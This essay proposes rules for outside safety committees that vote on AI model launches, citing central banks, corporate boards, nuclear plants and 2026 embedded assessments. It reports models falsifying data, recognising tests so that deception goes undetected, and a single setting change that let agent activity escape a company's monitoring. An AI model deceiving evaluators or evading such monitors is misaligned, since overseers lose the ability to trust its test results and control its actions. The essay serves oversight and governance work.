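AI companies release models often enough for a committee to vote on each release routinely, as central banks do on interest rates. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, assessed seven new OpenAI models between November 2025 and September 2026, according to its web page *A Science of Scheming*. That is close to the Bank of England's eight rate decisions a year, so the evidence from central banks on votes, number of members and terms of office should apply reasonably well to AI companies.

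Secrecy makes an AI committee's job harder because most of the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company, whereas an outside economist can check a central bank's case for a rate rise against published figures. Launch dates can also move by days, while central banks fix their meetings far in advance. And few people understand dangerous AI models well without having worked for a company that builds them.

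The biggest difference is that the worst outcomes are rare. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a committee is careful, as it is for corporate risk committees, and the committee's rules and conduct matter more.

Most AI companies have hardly begun to build this kind of oversight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on this criterion, and in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

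Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out a company's options in *How to design an AI ethics board*. They argue that no single design suits every company, and they reason mostly from examples. Evidence from other fields supports firmer advice on some of these design questions than on others.

### A launch that waits for a vote

Moderately strong evidence supports giving outsiders a vote and not just an advisory role. Axon's advisers delayed face recognition for years, but they could not stop the company from announcing armed drones for schools. The only outsiders known to have formally held back AI models, on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, had the power to require it. At the Bank of England, votes also recorded differences of judgement that discussion had not settled. But nobody has compared otherwise identical committees with and without votes.

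It is hard to make a committee's votes binding, because a company can usually abolish a committee it created. Schuett and colleagues suggest setting up the committee as a separate legal entity that has a contract with the company. Even then, the company could ignore a decision and pay damages for breaking the contract. They also mention a compromise in which the company's directors can override the committee, but only by as large a majority as the committee had for its decision.

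A company must also decide whether a launch needs the committee's consent or only the absence of a veto. If all members of a five-person committee vote, the two rules give the same result, since either three members approve or three object. But if one member is away, the other four can tie 2–2, in which case the launch waits under a consent rule and goes ahead under a veto rule. If each of the four is equally likely to vote either way, they will tie three times in eight.

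Requiring the committee's consent to a launch also gives its questions more force. The chair of OpenAI's committee testified that requests for more data had delayed models many times. Under a veto rule, management can leave a question unanswered and launch on schedule unless a majority of the committee votes to block the launch. The case for consent rests mainly on this reasoning, because there seems to be no direct comparison of the two rules.

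A company should need the committee's consent for more than launches. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the failure behind OpenAI's July 2026 incident arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. According to Not For Private Gain, AI agents crashed an internal OpenAI server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its hacking tests three days later. A rule could require the committee's consent before a company resumes tests after such a failure. The cases of Australia's central bank and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant are good evidence that important decisions can bypass a committee that waits for management to bring them.

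*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of events that should trigger a review by outside evaluators, including a large jump in a model's abilities, a change to the permissions of AI agents inside the company, and evidence that a safety control has failed. The same events could trigger referral to the committee. Staff would still have to recognise and report them, so the committee also needs its own ways to discover them.

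### How many outsiders, and who picks them

Outsiders should have a majority on a small committee, because three outsiders out of five can win a vote without any insider's help. The evidence on how outsiders use a majority is mixed. Korean boards, where outsiders held about half the seats, passed far fewer contested proposals unchanged than Chinese boards did, although Korea's insiders may have agreed with some of the objections. Australia's old central bank board had six outsiders out of nine and went at least a decade without overruling the executives.

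Existing AI ethics boards mostly have 10 to 20 members, according to Schuett and colleagues. That allows for more kinds of expertise, but recordings of research ethics boards suggest that most people on a large committee say little. A committee of five to seven, with two executives to explain the company's plans, seems a reasonable compromise, though the exact number is a judgement.

The best-supported rule is that management should not choose the outsiders. When American companies had to make their nominating committees fully independent, their boards became more likely to dismiss chief executives for poor results. Chinese directors dissented more after the chair who had appointed them left. Investors lost less from a director's death if that director owed the seat to the current chief executive. These studies have different weaknesses, but their results all support this rule.

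Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee pick the first members and that those members then choose their successors. This keeps management out, but it could produce a circle of friends, as it seems to have done on some research ethics boards. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post on Facebook and Instagram, reduces this risk a little by letting the public suggest candidates. If a government appointed the members, a minister who wanted faster AI development could choose people who agreed.

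The power to dismiss members matters as much as the power to appoint them. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for how a member voted.

Terms should probably be long and not renewable, though the evidence is only moderate. Outsiders at the Bank of England voted much like insiders for the first year or two, and in China, directors who could not be reappointed were more willing to object. But the share price evidence suggests that investors value independent directors less the longer they serve, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. A single term of about five years would allow for both concerns. If one of the five members' terms ended each year, a hostile chief executive who gained control of appointments would need more than two years to fill the three seats required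 for a majority.

The kinds of expertise the outsiders need are harder to specify. Davis-Besse's board needed someone who knew the research on corrosion, and lay members of research ethics boards mostly left the science to scientists. So at least two outsiders should be able to judge a safety test for themselves, because a single specialist would have nobody to check their reasoning. Someone who has run a hospital or a power station might be better than either specialist at noticing when managers play down bad news.

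Most qualified specialists will have some past connection with the industry. Charnock and colleagues, writing about outside evaluators, think excluding everyone with such a connection would be impractical and undesirable. They prefer disclosing and managing conflicts, with waiting periods before evaluators can join a company they assessed or one of its competitors. A committee could apply the same rules to its members.

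### What they can find out

Evidence from every field suggests that outsiders need their own access to information, but none of it reliably estimates how much difference access makes. One study found outside directors helpful only where information was easy to obtain, but its method was flawed. The case histories are more persuasive. In Australia and at Davis-Besse, management or staff had information that the outsiders needed but did not receive.

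Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold facts, send them late or bury them in long documents if it controls what overseers read. They recommend that boards cross-check several sources, including internal auditors and trusted employees. Charnock and colleagues propose a good default for evaluators that a committee could copy. Under it, the company grants every request for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and it must share that reason.

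Reading all this takes time and staff. Axon's old board officially met twice a year, and the company paid members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta paid into a trust several years in advance so that it could not threaten to cut off the money after an unwelcome decision. A safety committee would need much less than Meta's board, which handles many individual cases. Two or three analysts who report to the committee and have the right to talk to anyone in the company would be a large improvement on part-time members working alone.

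### What people outside can learn

Moderate evidence supports publishing the committee's votes and reasons. Publication made newer members of the US rate-setting committee better prepared but more cautious, and in China it led to press coverage and investigations. Neither finding shows that it improves decisions. But without publication, outsiders who are losing an argument can warn people outside the company only by leaking or resigning.

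A company could reasonably object that announcing a delay would reveal an unreleased model to its rivals. It could instead publish the vote when the model comes out, and report once a year how many models the committee delayed and for how long. Reporting the votes of outsiders and executives separately, for example "outsiders 1–2, executives 2–0", would avoid the ambiguity of Australia's bare totals without naming anyone.

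A company could adopt a comply-or-explain rule, like the one in Britain's nuclear site licences, for the committee's recommendations on matters that don't need its consent. The evidence that this works is weak because it rests on the rule's logic, not on measured results, but the rule imposes little burden.

### A model ten days from launch

An invented case shows how these rules work together. A company plans to release a model in ten days, and its safety committee has three outsiders and two executives. Outside testers had three days with the model, and it misbehaved in fewer than 1% of their tests. But in about half of them, the model wrote that it might be in a test.

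Something close to this happened when Apollo Research tested a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model. Astra also showed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the three-day limit, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

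A little arithmetic explains why good behaviour can mean so little. Suppose the committee initially believes there is a 10% chance that the model would deceive its makers when it mattered, and that an honest model always passes the tests. If a deceptive model could not recognise a test, it might pass only 20% of the time, and a pass would reduce the committee's estimate to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

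If a deceptive model can recognise tests and passes them 90% of the time, the same calculation gives about 9%, so the tests have barely changed the estimate.

Under the weak rules, the chief executive appoints the outsiders for renewable one-year terms, management writes the committee's papers, and the launch goes ahead unless three members object. Under the strong rules, the outsiders serve single five-year terms, management has no say in choosing them, the committee has two analysts, and the launch needs three votes to go ahead. In both versions, one outsider is ill on the day of the vote.

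| Days before launch | Weak rules | Strong rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Members receive a summary saying that the model misbehaved in fewer than 1% of outside tests | The analysts read the testers' full report and warn members that the model often suspected a test |
| 8 | An outsider asks how long the testers had; management promises to find out | Members question the testers, who want to examine earlier versions of the model |
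| 5 | Management has not replied | Management agrees to provide the earlier versions and says the work will take two weeks |
| 3 | Two outsiders object and the two executives do not, so the veto fails | Two outsiders vote against and the two executives vote for, so the launch lacks a third vote |
| 0 | The company releases the model | The testers are still at work |

The members split 2–2 in both versions, and the outcomes differ only because of the consent rule. Assuming the same split under the weak rules is generous to them, because outsiders who had seen only the summary would have had little reason to object, and the chief executive could have declined to reappoint them if they did.

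The earlier versions of the model could be informative because a model may learn to recognise tests during training. If it behaved badly halfway through training and then suddenly improved, the testers would want to know whether it had become honest or just more careful. The testers might also find nothing, and the company would have lost two weeks.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, d the chance that the extra tests would reveal it, H the harm if the company launched anyway, and C the cost of waiting. Leaving aside the cost of repairing a flaw, waiting is worthwhile if

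p × d × H > C

With p at 9%, d at 50% and a delay that costs $50 million, the committee should wait if the harm would exceed about $1.1 billion. A model that could help people attack power grids would clearly justify waiting. A sensible committee would let its chair alone approve small updates to weak models, since these would not justify a delay.

The delay may also change the next launch, because managers who have lost two weeks will probably bring the testers in earlier.

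### How outside evidence can reach a committee

The committee in the example relied on outside testers, whose access depends on the company. In 2026 AI companies began to allow embedded assessments, in which independent researchers work inside a company with access to its systems, documents and staff. Charnock and colleagues write that the first took place at Anthropic in March, when one researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents.

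METR found that changing a single setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which then largely escaped monitoring. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. A committee member reading reports would have had almost no chance of finding it. Anthropic fixed another bug within 24 hours of hearing about it, which suggests that companies will make easy repairs without pressure from a committee. Outsiders with a vote matter more when a repair would delay a launch.

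On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their tasks and many of the terms.

| Organisation | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
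| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, the Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can also take concerns directly to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask for the removal of non-public information and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.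 For those models, the committee will be the only overseer outside management that is sure to see the results.

This arrangement pairs assessors, who have technical skill and time but no power over a launch, with a committee that has the power but apparently no staff to look for problems. A committee bound by confidentiality can also read evidence that a company has good reasons not to publish. For example, Anthropic removed from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR was free to say so, but readers still could not check its reasoning, whereas directors or trustees who saw the full version could.

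OpenAI still controls much of what the assessors will learn. It must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

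Huo reports that Apollo's team must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

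Even so, the terms are better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. Transluce has editorial control of its report, apart from the restrictions it has disclosed.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that good access will achieve little if nobody has to act on the findings. A committee with a consent rule could fix this by refusing to vote until it has both the assessors' report and management's written reply. It could also tell the company to grant an assessor's request for access before the vote. Transluce will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused, so the public will be able to see whether the committee let important refusals stand.

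### What the law requires

Recent laws and codes give outsiders more of a role in testing and auditing AI companies than in deciding what they release. Charnock and colleagues quote several of the main provisions. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's safety framework rules. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

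California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). None of these provisions gives outsiders a vote on whether a model is released.

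SB 53 could still strengthen a committee indirectly. Not For Private Gain explains that a developer can face penalties under the law for breaking its own published framework. If the framework said that no model may launch without the committee's consent, overruling the committee could presumably bring a penalty.

That gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code, and Not For Private Gain calls it weaker than the company's main safety policy. For instance, the main policy commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators when possible, but the new framework says only that the company "may" seek outside input. A law that specified the committee's minimum powers would remove this incentive.

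### Would outsiders do more harm than good?

A committee with a consent rule will sometimes be slow. Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring too large a majority can bias a board towards inaction, which is not always safe. If criminals are exploiting a fault in a released model, the company should not have to wait a week for a vote on the repair. The rules should let managers withdraw a model or fix a safety fault at once and report to the committee afterwards. For planned launches, the company can avoid much of the delay by having assessors test earlier versions while training continues.

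Outsiders will also know less than the people who built the AI system, but that alone is not a reason to leave them out. In the model of the Bank of England's committee, less accurate outsiders still slightly improved decisions. Nobody has measured the effect at an AI company.

Schuett and colleagues raise the possibility that employees may become less careful because they expect the committee to catch their mistakes. This would be most dangerous if the committee could make only superficial checks. Suppose a company's own staff catch 90% of serious flaws and the committee catches 20% of the rest. Together they miss 8%. If the staff became careless and caught only 85%, the company would miss 12%, which is more than the 10% that careful staff would miss without a committee. So the committee should check how well the staff do their tests but never take over the testing.

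Leaks are a danger, because details of a model's training are valuable to competitors and some test results could help criminals. To reduce the risk, members and assessors can read the most sensitive material in the company's offices, on its computers, with a record of what they open. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators under strict rules could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival. The same reasoning counts against appointing people who run other technology companies to the committee. The risk of leaks doesn't justify hiding safety findings from the committee, since a company that trusts hundreds of engineers with confidential information can probably trust five directors with it too.

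The most serious objection is that a respectable committee could help a company argue that it needs no regulation. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argues that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows the risk of relying on companies to police themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that voluntary assessments can also expose well-meaning developers to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that refuse to take part.

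The nuclear cases suggest that committees work better alongside a regulator than in place of one, since the threat of an order got Davis-Besse's operator to act when its own review board had not. An AI regulator could draw on a committee's work by reading its minutes, asking management why it rejected the committee's advice, and interviewing members who resigned. To do that, it would need the legal power to stop a launch and staff who understood the models.
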